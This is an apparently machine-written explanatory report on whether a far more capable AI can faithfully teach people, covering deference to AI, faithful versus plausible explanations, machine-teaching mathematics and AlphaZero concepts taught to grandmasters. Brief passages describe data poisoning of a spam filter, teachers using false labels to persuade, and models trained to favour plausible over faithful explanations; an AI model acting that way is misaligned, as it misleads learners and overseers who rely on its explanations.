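# Can a much more capable AI faithfully teach humans what it knows?

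## What faithful teaching means and where it can fail

Some AI systems know things that no person knows. Chess programs have outplayed world champions for decades, a Go program beat one of the best professionals in 2016, and by 2026 language models could settle major open problems in mathematics. Research on faithful teaching is about whether such systems can pass on what they know to people. Teaching is faithful when the learner ends up with knowledge that is true, that the AI relies on, and that the learner can use without help. A lesson can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

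One reason to want faithful teaching is that a field like mathematics aims at understanding as well as answers. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists call problem-solving a mere proxy for understanding. The other reason is practical, since a person who cannot learn from a stronger system can only obey it or ignore it, and mixing the two tends to give worse results than always obeying. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Where the AI alone beat the people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by about half a standard deviation. In one experiment they discuss, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right and the people 55%. People who saw the AI's prediction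 and then made up their own minds got 69%, which is worse than if they had copied it every time.

That result is a small-scale version of an argument philosophers make for obedience. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it "AI Preemptionism". It holds that if a system reliably outperforms you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because giving them any weight lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects the policy because the AI may have missed something the person knows, its mistakes are hard to notice, and a doctor who replaces medical reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has nothing left to reason from. Lange would have people defer by default but still weigh their own reasons, and withhold deference when, for example, the system shows recurring errors or they have evidence it probably did not consider. This seems right, but it assumes the person has reasons worth weighing.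 In a field where the AI is far ahead, teaching is the obvious source of those reasons.

Some deference is harmless. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes "direct grasp", where a person can reconstruct and defend an argument, from "warranted deference", where the person cannot do this but has good reason to trust the grasp of whoever produced the argument. Patients trust their doctors this way. Normally such trust leads back to a person who has direct grasp, but no such person exists for knowledge that only a machine has.

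### What a model knows, and whom it is ahead of

In this report, a model knows something if it can use it reliably, even if it cannot state it. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a work on measuring what language models know, calls the matter controversial and relies on the model's outputs instead.

A system's behaviour alone doesn't show what produces it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but the result would only describe the behaviour better, without explaining what inside the network produces it. Budding, following the philosopher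 Martin Davies, reserves the term "tacit knowledge" for a rule that corresponds to a structure in the system that causes its answers, even though nobody wrote the rule down. Budding argues that large language models can have such knowledge. If the network uses pupils, a learner who comes away with the rule about ears can sort these pictures but hasn't learned what the network knows.

Not all of a machine's advantage over people is knowledge, either. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. The paper sets aside the first. A person can learn little from an engine that wins only because it examines millions more positions.

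Researchers have drawn machine and human knowledge as two overlapping circles, M and H. Each includes the concepts used and the abilities those concepts support. The overlap is what both know, and M minus H is what only machines know. As an example of M minus H, they give move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong and novel move that surprised Lee and the commentators. They then tried to teach some of M minus H to chess grandmasters.

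Human and AI concepts do overlap, though the overlap seems to be partial. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself and never saw a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. This fits the picture of two overlapping circles, but a layer where human concepts are hard to find doesn't necessarily contain better ones.

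The capability gap is how much better the AI is than the learner at the task being taught, so it varies with both the task and the learner. Similarly, on the definition Lange adopts, epistemic authority holds only for a particular person in a particular domain at a particular time. The experiment on hotel reviews had another version that used photographs of birds, with an AI of the same accuracy and participants from the same pool. The AI scored 73% in both versions. That was 18 points above the people on hotel reviews, but 8 points below them on birds, where they scored 81%. On the bird task, people and AI together reached 90%.

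### Correct, faithful and plausible explanations

Most teaching involves explaining, and an explanation can be good in one way but not in another. In an invented chess position, White has castled, and the king stands on g1 behind three pawns that have not moved. The engine recommends pushing the pawn at the edge of the board one square, from h2 to h3. A student asks why and receives three explanations.

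- **The escape square.** White's last rook is about to leave the back row to join an attack. Once it goes, a black rook landing on that row would give checkmate, because the king's own pawns hem it in. Moving the pawn frees h2 for the king.
- **The guard on g4.** A pawn on h3 controls g4 and keeps Black's knight off that square.
- **The pawn storm.** The move prepares g2–g4 and an assault on the black king.

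Suppose the escape-square explanation is true and is the engine's actual reason for the move. The explanation about guarding g4 is also true, but the engine would have recommended the move without that benefit. The pawn-storm explanation is false, because in this position the advance would expose White's own king and lose. It still sounds like advice from a good chess manual, and many club players would accept it.

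A correct explanation is true of the subject, whether or not the model used it. A faithful explanation describes what drove the model's answer. A plausible explanation is convincing to its reader, whether or not it is correct or faithful. The contrast between faithful and plausible is standard in research on language models, and many writers take it from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The contrast between faithful and correct comes up less often, but *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with the right argument for solving the task.

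In the chess example, one could find the engine's reason for recommending h3 by changing the position. The engine no longer recommends h3 if the king has another way out, but it still does if Black's knight is removed.

An explanation can also be faithful to a model's reasoning but wrong about the subject. Budding retells the case of an image classifier that labelled photographs of horses correctly because every horse photograph in its training set carried a watermark. "It has a watermark" would be a faithful explanation of why the classifier answered "horse", but it would mislead someone trying to learn what a horse looks like.

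If an explanation is true, it may hardly matter to a beginner whether the engine used it, since knowing about g4 is useful wherever it comes from. But chess players already know about g4. If the aim is to learn what only the machine knows, a true explanation that played no part in the machine's choice may only repeat part of H. A further problem arises when the material becomes too hard for the learner to check. The main evidence that an explanation is right is then the AI's record of success, and that record supports the explanation only if the AI actually relied on it.

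Plausibility offers no such support, and it is the easiest of the three to produce. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suspect that training language models on human ratings favours explanations that sound right over explanations that describe the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only test for it through proxies and the proxies disagree. Selecting for plausibility could be especially damaging when the explanation concerns something in M minus H. An expert judges explanations against H, so an accurate one may well sound wrong at first, and the expert may prefer the pawn storm explanation.

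This is where teaching starts to become persuasion, which means changing what a person believes by means that would work equally well if the belief were false. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists teaching and persuasion as separate purposes of explanation, and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer. The pawn storm explanation persuades through a familiar idea and a confident tone, which could justify a bad move equally well. Persuasion can also lead to true beliefs. A student who accepts the escape square explanation only because the engine is strong has been persuaded, even though the explanation is correct. Playing the position out tests the explanation itself, because when the student removes the rook and lets Black's rook land on the back row, the result is checkmate only if the explanation is true.

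### Where the knowledge gets lost

For teaching to succeed, someone has to get the knowledge out of the model, choose a message that conveys it, make sure the learner absorbs it, and test what the learner now knows. Knowledge can be lost at any of these steps, and a failed test alone isn't enough to identify which one.

The trouble starts with getting it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to each of three small language models and collected 1,000 sampled answers per question. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

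$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They then computed K with two kinds of scoring. One used only the probabilities behind the model's visible output, and the other used a simple classifier they had trained on the model's internal activity. K was higher with the classifier for all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

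The experiment used facts about spouses, authors and record labels, which people already know, so it concerns getting knowledge out of the model rather than M minus H. It also stretches the idea of knowing as reliable use, since finding the answers required an outside tool. Still, when Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to pick among the sampled answers, performance rose by 12% in relative terms, so some of the information was usable.

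Choosing what to tell a student is a separate skill from knowing the subject. *AgentBrew* (2026) describes a strong model writing notes for a much weaker one. The notes often skip intermediate reasoning, use words that do not match the student's vocabulary, or give steps too coarse to follow. Such notes can still look fine to the teacher, so the system keeps a note only if it helps the student succeed at a task it had failed. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) reports that a teacher model does better when it first builds a profile of its student, and that the saved lessons still help when the teacher is no longer present. Both results concern models teaching models. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for people, a language model that works out over a conversation what its user understands and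 explains accordingly, but they do not test it experimentally.

Even a well-chosen message fails if the learner can't grasp it with help. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of what a learner can do with help, but not yet alone, the zone of proximal development. In the passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, he defines it as the distance between what a learner can solve independently and what the same learner can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Schut and colleagues suggest that parts of M minus H may fall inside this zone for the world's best chess players. Vygotsky was writing about children, but the analogy is useful. A concept that a grandmaster can learn from examples may lie far outside a beginner's zone, and some of what machines know may lie outside everyone's.

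Learners can also apply a lesson too broadly, like the student who now pushes the edge pawn in every game. *Transferable XAI* (2026) notes that people who apply an AI's explanation to new cases too readily misunderstand the system, while those who apply it too little gain nothing from having learned it.

The most common mistake in testing whether the teaching worked is to count agreement with the AI as learning. A student who sees the engine recommend h3 and plays it may have learned nothing. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that in many studies where people did better with AI help, the AI was more accurate than they were, so always following its advice would have been enough. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with a stronger AI beat people working alone by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.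 Those scores were measured while people had the advice in front of them, so they don't show how well people would do once it is gone.

Most of this research was not designed to produce learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without that feedback, the human and AI together clearly performed worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its interval included zero. The comparison is correlational, and it still measures the performance of people and AI together.

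A transfer test, in which the student solves unseen problems without the teacher's help, gives better evidence. Agreement with the engine is informative there because the student has nothing to copy. The student could still find h3 for the wrong reason, so the test needs positions where different reasons lead to different moves. One might have a king trapped on the back row and no black knight near g4. Another might have a king with plenty of room and a knight about to jump to g4, in a position where h3 is a mistake. A student who learned only about g4 will get both wrong.

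## Teaching through chosen examples

The chess positions that would test a student's grasp of h3 could also teach it. A student who sees the engine push the pawn when the king is boxed in, and leave it alone when the king has room, can work out the reason without being told. Machine teaching is the mathematical study of choosing such examples. It reverses ordinary machine learning, in which a program starts with data and looks for a rule that fits. The teacher already has the rule, called the target, and looks for data that will lead a particular learner to it.

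Choosing examples is useful when a teacher knows a rule but can't simply state it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that ability directly into a student's head. The geologist can still pick good rocks to show the student. An AI whose knowledge is tacit is in much the same position.

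### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is labelled "no" if it is below some threshold and "yes" otherwise. How many labelled numbers does a learner need to find the threshold to within 0.001?

Suppose a learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, using numbers labelled "yes" if they are above it and "no" if they are below. If the numbers are random, the learner needs about 1,000 of them, because n random numbers are about 1/n apart and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs only about 10. The best plan is to ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time, which halves it, and ten halvings shrink it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples, 0.2995 labelled "no" and 0.3005 labelled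 "yes". Two examples, placed closer together, would still be enough if the permitted error were a millionth, because the teacher doesn't have to search.

The computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced the teaching dimension in the early 1990s. It is the smallest number of examples that rules out every hypothesis the learner can consider except the target. If the threshold has to be a multiple of 0.001, the two examples above leave 0.300 as the only possibility. One example would not be enough, so the teaching dimension is two.

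The number of examples needed depends on the alternatives as well as on the target. Suppose at most one of 100 boxes holds a prize. A teacher can show that the prize is in box 37 by opening that box, but showing that there is no prize requires opening all 100, because the prize could be in any box left closed.

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\hat\theta=\text{Learn}(D)$$

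Here D is the set of examples, and $\hat\theta$ is what the learner believes after seeing them. The teaching risk measures how far that belief is from what the teacher wants. The teaching cost can be the number of examples or the effort they demand, and η sets how much the cost counts. The learner solves the inner problem, Learn(D), by finding a belief that fits the data. The teacher solves the outer problem by choosing data that lead the learner to the intended belief. To do this, the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from the data.

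Finding the smallest adequate set of examples is often impractical. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) proved that the problem is NP-hard for the learners they studied, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They instead added one example at a time, always the one that helps most by their measure, and proved that this gets reasonably close to the optimum.

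### When a false example works better than a true one

The threshold learner takes every example at face value. Many learners are more cautious, and caution changes what a teacher should show them. Ridge regression is a standard way to fit a line while keeping the slope small. For a line through zero, y = wx, and a single example (x, y), the learner picks the slope w that minimises

$$(wx-y)^2+\lambda w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat w=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

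The penalty λ controls how strongly the learner shrinks its estimate towards zero. Let the target be y = 2x and the penalty 1.

The honest example (1, 2) lies on the line, but the learner infers a slope of 2/(1 + 1) = 1, half the true value. The false example (1, 4) gives the correct slope, 4/(1 + 1) = 2, because the exaggeration cancels the learner's caution. A more extreme honest example, (10, 20), gives 200/101, or about 1.98.

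Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if it has to use correct labels and lying if it may attach any label to any example. They note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. A teacher rewarded only for where the learner ends up would lie, because the lie brings the learner to the target of 2, while honest labels leave it at 1.98, an error of 0.02. The error under honest teaching depends on which examples are available. If the teacher could only show x = 1, it would need 100 copies of (1, 2) to reach 1.98.

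The learner who saw (1, 4) has the correct slope, 2, but its only example contradicts it, because a slope of 2 predicts 2 at that point, not 4. A person in this position could use the rule but couldn't defend it. The trick is a case of persuasion because it would also work for any other slope. The label 6 produces a slope of 3, and the label −2 produces a slope of −1.

Data poisoning uses the same mathematics. An attacker chooses changes to a system's training data so that the system learns what the attacker wants. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a spam filter keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives, and an attacker who knows the adjustment rule sends emails designed to move the threshold until certain spam gets through. The attacker acts as the teacher and the filter as the student, and a penalty term keeps the changes small enough to escape notice.

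Correct labels limit what a teacher can do to a learner, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. With true examples of y = 2x, the ridge learner's slope can't exceed 2, but it can be far lower. Training on the single example (0.1, 0.2) gives a slope of about 0.02.

A teacher can greatly improve learning just by selecting examples. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher that cannot invent examples and can only discard some from a random, correctly labelled sample. The learner places the threshold between "no" and "yes" midway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it sees. Given all n examples, its error is on the order of 1/n. If the teacher passes on only the "no" and the "yes" whose midpoint is closest to the true threshold, the error falls to the order of 1/n². For 1,000 examples, that is roughly a millionth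 instead of a thousandth. But a teacher with other aims could choose a pair that misleads the learner. If the threshold is 0.3, a "no" at 0.1 and a "yes" at 0.9 are both correctly labelled, but they lead this learner to 0.5. Someone who checked every label would find no errors, and would have to look at the examples the teacher left out to catch the problem.

### When the teacher misjudges the learner

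So far, the teacher has known exactly how the learner learns. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) called this a strong assumption, and the ridge example shows what happens when it fails. The target slope is still 2, and the teacher below believes that the penalty is 1.

| Example shown | Slope learned if the penalty is 0 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
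| (1, 2), honest | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (1, 4), false | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| (10, 20), honest and extreme | 2 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The false label teaches one learner the true slope but badly misleads the other two. A learner with no penalty fits the label as given and ends up with double the true slope. The extreme honest example works almost equally well for all three. Honesty therefore has a practical advantage here as well as an ethical one, because a false label has to match the learner's bias exactly, while strong true evidence outweighs the bias whatever its size.

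A teacher can also find out about the learner by asking questions. After showing (1, 2), it could ask for a prediction at x = 1. An answer of 1 means the penalty is 1, and 2/3 means it is 2. Real answers are noisy, so one question is rarely enough. Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022) tested this approach on simulated ridge learners in *Know Thy Student*. When teachers guessed the penalty, the learner's error grew with the range of possible penalties and could become arbitrarily large. Asking five questions first brought the error close to the minimum.

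But in a second simulation, where the learners only had to separate two distinct groups of points, guessing worked as well as asking. The teacher got too little information when these learners reported only which group a point belonged to, so Wang and colleagues had them report how far the point was from their boundary between the groups. If people are like these learners, a tutor might learn more by asking how sure a student is than by marking answers right or wrong.

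A learner that knows someone is choosing the examples can ask why the teacher picked this one and not another, so it often needs fewer examples. Taken too far, this becomes a code rather than teaching. Teacher and learner could number all the rules and examples in advance and agree that example 12 stands for rule 12. One example would then always be enough, whatever its label. Researchers call this collusion and try to exclude it, but Zhu and colleagues report that there is no generally accepted definition of it.

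### What happens when the learners are people

The two-example solution to the threshold problem would be a poor lesson for a person, who may not be able to tell 0.2995 from 0.3005. Zhu modelled this by penalizing examples more the closer together they are, so the best pair is some distance apart.

Memory matters even when people can see the difference. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues tested this by having 600 people learn to sort lines into two categories by length. Each person saw 20 training lines with feedback and then 60 test lines without it. Near the boundary, a line's category was partly random, so even a perfect learner would get about 22% of test lines wrong.

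Patil and colleagues computed the best training lines for two models of a learner who judges each new line by comparing it with remembered ones. A learner with almost unlimited recall would reach the 22% error floor whether the training lines were clustered close to the boundary, far from it or spread evenly. For a learner with limited recall, the predicted error was about 25% with lines far from the boundary, 26% with evenly spread lines, 33% with random lines and 40% with lines close to the boundary.

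People behaved like the learner with limited recall. Those who trained on far or spread-out lines did better than those who trained on random ones, while those who trained on lines close to the boundary, the optimal lesson for a machine, did worse. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the worse result, since 97% could pick the longer of the two lines nearest the boundary when they saw them side by side. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen lines, because some random lines had labels that contradicted the boundary and none of the chosen lines did. Even with this advantage, the lines near the boundary taught people less than random ones.

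Singla and colleagues accounted for human unreliability differently. In their model, a learner keeps a rule until an example contradicts it, then switches at random to another, favouring rules that fit the earlier examples better. The classical theory instead assumes that learners abandon a rule for good after one contradiction. To find out which rules people might start with when telling butterflies from moths, the researchers had 60 online workers label 160 images and inferred each worker's rule from the answers.

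They then taught other workers and tested them on new images without feedback. The three tasks were sorting invented insects (780 people), telling butterflies from moths (300) and spotting an endangered woodpecker (520). Teaching clearly beat no teaching on all three. The advantage over randomly chosen examples was less certain, with p-values of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers. Their method also beat the classical one, which started with hard examples. Their method started with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, though it wasn't programmed to do so.

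A teacher can optimise the order of examples as well as the choice of them. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) optimised sequences of 10,000 words for teaching a neural network to read aloud. The network, a model of a beginning reader, did better on new words after training on these sequences than on sequences based on word frequency. Nobody yet knows whether children would benefit.

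A fixed lesson cannot respond to a student's mistakes. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) built a computer teacher that updates its model of each student after every answer, then shows the image that should most reduce the student's remaining errors. They tested it on Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals and leaves, with 25 to 35 people for each combination of method and subject. Students of the adaptive teacher got 73% of the test images right on average, against 67% for students shown random images. Students got 64% with a version that fixed the order in advance, assuming they would answer everything correctly, so planning for the wrong learner again seems to have been no better than choosing images at random.

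Another comparison group repeatedly saw only the most typical image of each category. These students looked successful during the lesson but scored lowest on the test, at 58%. Tight clusters of clear cases worked well in the line experiment, probably because lines vary only in length, while photographs of one species vary in many ways that a student has to learn to ignore. Variety also caused problems for the adaptive teacher, which did no better than random choice on leaves because each category contained several species that looked different and students tended to focus on one of them.

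In all these studies, the only feedback was the correct label. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) added heatmaps highlighting the parts of an image that led a neural network to its answer. About 40 people in each condition saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new ones without help. The table gives the percentage they got right.

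| Task | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | Chosen images | Chosen images with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Retina scans (3 diagnoses) | 51 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47 | 59 | 52 | 46 |
| Chinese characters, using human judgements | – | – | 53 | 65 |

On retina scans, choosing the images helped, explaining them also helped, and doing both raised accuracy by 21 points. This is the most encouraging result of the group, since few people know what to look for in a retina scan. The gain on butterflies was small.

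The teacher initially failed with Chinese characters. It chose images according to the network's own measure of similarity, and its fourth choice was an odd-looking version of the character it had just shown. Most students got it wrong, and they did worse on that character afterwards. Mac Aodha and colleagues then replaced the network's judgements with human ones. They based the similarity measure on how 51 people had grouped the characters, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. Accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. They made both changes at once, but without heatmaps the new similarity measure barely helped (53% against 52%).

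### From categories to strategies

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach someone an invented species that varied between two extremes. They most often chose the midpoint when giving one picture, the two extremes when giving two, and the midpoint and both extremes when giving three. These choices closely matched a rule that picks examples that together represent the whole range. The study didn't measure whether anyone learned from the chosen pictures, but a student who expects a teacher to choose this way could misinterpret examples from a machine that chooses differently.

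Examples can also show how a system makes decisions. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people to predict the movements of simulated robots, one of which was a taxi that delivers a package on a grid of twelve squares. The taxi loses one point for every move and extra points for driving through mud. The learner has to work out the mud penalty by watching the taxi. If the taxi takes two extra moves to avoid the mud, the penalty is at least two points. If it drives through the mud when the way round takes four extra moves, the penalty is at most four. Together, the two demonstrations show that the penalty is between two and four points, just as two numbers bracket the threshold.

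Earlier studies of this kind had shown people only correct behaviour, and people's understanding of the subtler policies seemed to stop improving beyond a certain point. Narayan added demonstrations in which the robot acted wrongly and had people correct them. Seeing these mistakes and explaining their own reasoning appeared to help people remember the policy over time. The wrong demonstrations aren't lies in Zhu and colleagues' sense, because the learner's task is to correct them.

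The broadest skill anyone has tried to teach in this line of work is the search strategy from the threshold problem, which is to ask the question that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught it using faulty electrical circuits. Participants chose the most informative test for locating a fault, and later did the same for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. One group learned from examples alone. A second also got explanations that language models had written from a program the system had learned, and a third got short explanations by experts.

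The language models' explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, and the experts' short explanations helped only people who had started out stronger. Yet three language models, two of which had also written explanations, had rated the machine-written ones above the handmade templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. The findings are exploratory, but they are a reason to test lessons on students rather than rely on a model's opinion of them. Ai and colleagues suspect that an explanation stops helping when following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

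In nearly all of these experiments, the machine taught people something that other people already knew. Retina specialists had supplied the diagnoses, and biologists can tell the butterflies apart. The taxi experiment comes closer to a machine passing on its own knowledge, because people inferred the costs that determined the taxi's behaviour, but its designers had chosen those costs. The tasks were also small enough to learn in one sitting, and most of the tests came straight after the lesson.

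The mathematics is also limited because it generally assumes that the target is among the hypotheses the learner can consider. Singla and colleagues and Mac Aodha and colleagues ensured this by removing the teaching images that their target rule got wrong. Nobody can do the same for a concept that only a machine has, and if a learner lacks a feature that the concept depends on, even the best examples may not be enough. Schut and colleagues attempted this harder kind of teaching with the puzzles they gave to chess grandmasters.

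## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that it uses and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. In one of their positions, White is attacking a weakened black king with its queen and rooks, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

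Researchers can look for a familiar idea in a network, such as control of the centre, by collecting positions with and without it and comparing the network's activity on the two sets. This doesn't work for an idea nobody has had yet, because nobody can label the examples. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's own preferences to label them.

### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses the network to explore sequences of moves, called lines, and picks the one it rates highest. It also keeps its ratings of the lines it rejected, so every position comes with a chosen line and several lower-rated ones.

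The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers a line for a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for one idea. The vector assigns a weight to each unit in one layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score on the concept. If the concept is what made the chosen line attractive, positions along that line should score higher than positions at the same depth along a worse line. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the vector v that solves

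$$\min_{v}\ \|v\|_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad v^\top z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the layer's activity at step t of the chosen line and the worse line, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising this sum pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so a working version must require the chosen line to score higher by some margin.

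An invented layer with three units shows how this works.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, chosen line | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Step 1, worse line | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Step 2, chosen line | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Step 2, worse line | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Unit 1 is higher on the worse line at step 1 and on the chosen line at step 2, while unit 3 has the same value on both lines at each step. Only unit 2 is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so the sparsest vector puts all its weight on unit 2.

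Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 units each, and a huge number of vectors would fit any single pair of lines. They narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off from the chosen one a move or more later, and requiring the chosen line to outscore those as well. They ignored pairs whose two lines AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they required the chosen line to score lower instead.

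They also looked where unfamiliar ideas seemed most likely, in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, meaning the stronger one should score about 61% against the other, so the differences between them are things AlphaZero learned late. To choose which layers of the network to search, they fed it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions of activity each set produced. AlphaZero's games produced more than the human games in one late layer (8,269 versus 7,857) and in the layer that proposes moves (6,771 versus 6,544), so they searched those two layers for concepts. Two layers in between showed almost no difference.

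### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors found this way stand for ideas that people already have, or fit only a single position. The first filter keeps a concept only if a weaker network can learn it from examples. These examples, called prototypes, are positions in which the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one at every step. The student is an earlier training version of AlphaZero that can play chess but picks the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. It trains on some prototypes by imitating AlphaZero's move preferences and is then tested on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

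To check whether students improved simply by copying a stronger player, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training. The students picked their moves without any search, so they can't have improved by calculating further ahead. However, students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught with random positions. The prototypes seem to be good chess lessons in general, and some of the students' improvement may have had little to do with the particular concept.

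The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions of activity from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\|^2$$

The first term is the error left after the best reconstruction from human games, and the second is the same error for AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if the difference is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first one, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original vectors.

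The novelty filter is weaker evidence than the teachability filter. It measures what appears in human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely play it because it is risky or hard to carry out. It also analyzes both sets of games with AlphaZero's network, which learned from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex chess idea is related to a general one players already know. They argue that such an idea can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces.

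### The lesson and the test

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All have held a world championship title of some kind. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, because the researchers wanted to try as many concepts as possible in the players' limited time.

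In the first test, each grandmaster saw four puzzles per concept, chose a move for each puzzle and wrote down the reasoning behind it. The grandmaster then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally took a second test on unseen puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles randomly between the two tests. According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for each test, or seven and a half to ten minutes per puzzle, and one hour to study the solutions.

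The lesson contained no words. Schut and colleagues say they left them out to avoid the ways a generated explanation can go wrong. The worry is reasonable, because Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found that language models asked directly to explain engine moves often just describe surface features of the board. Grandmasters who are shown AlphaZero's own lines see what it would actually play, but they may not learn why.

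The lesson was also demanding by the standards of machine teaching. The researchers never told the players which puzzles shared a concept, so a grandmaster with 12 solutions had to sort them into groups and work out what united each group. The method chose prototypes that fitted the concept vector, without considering which would best rule out a person's wrong guesses.

All four players did better on the second test.

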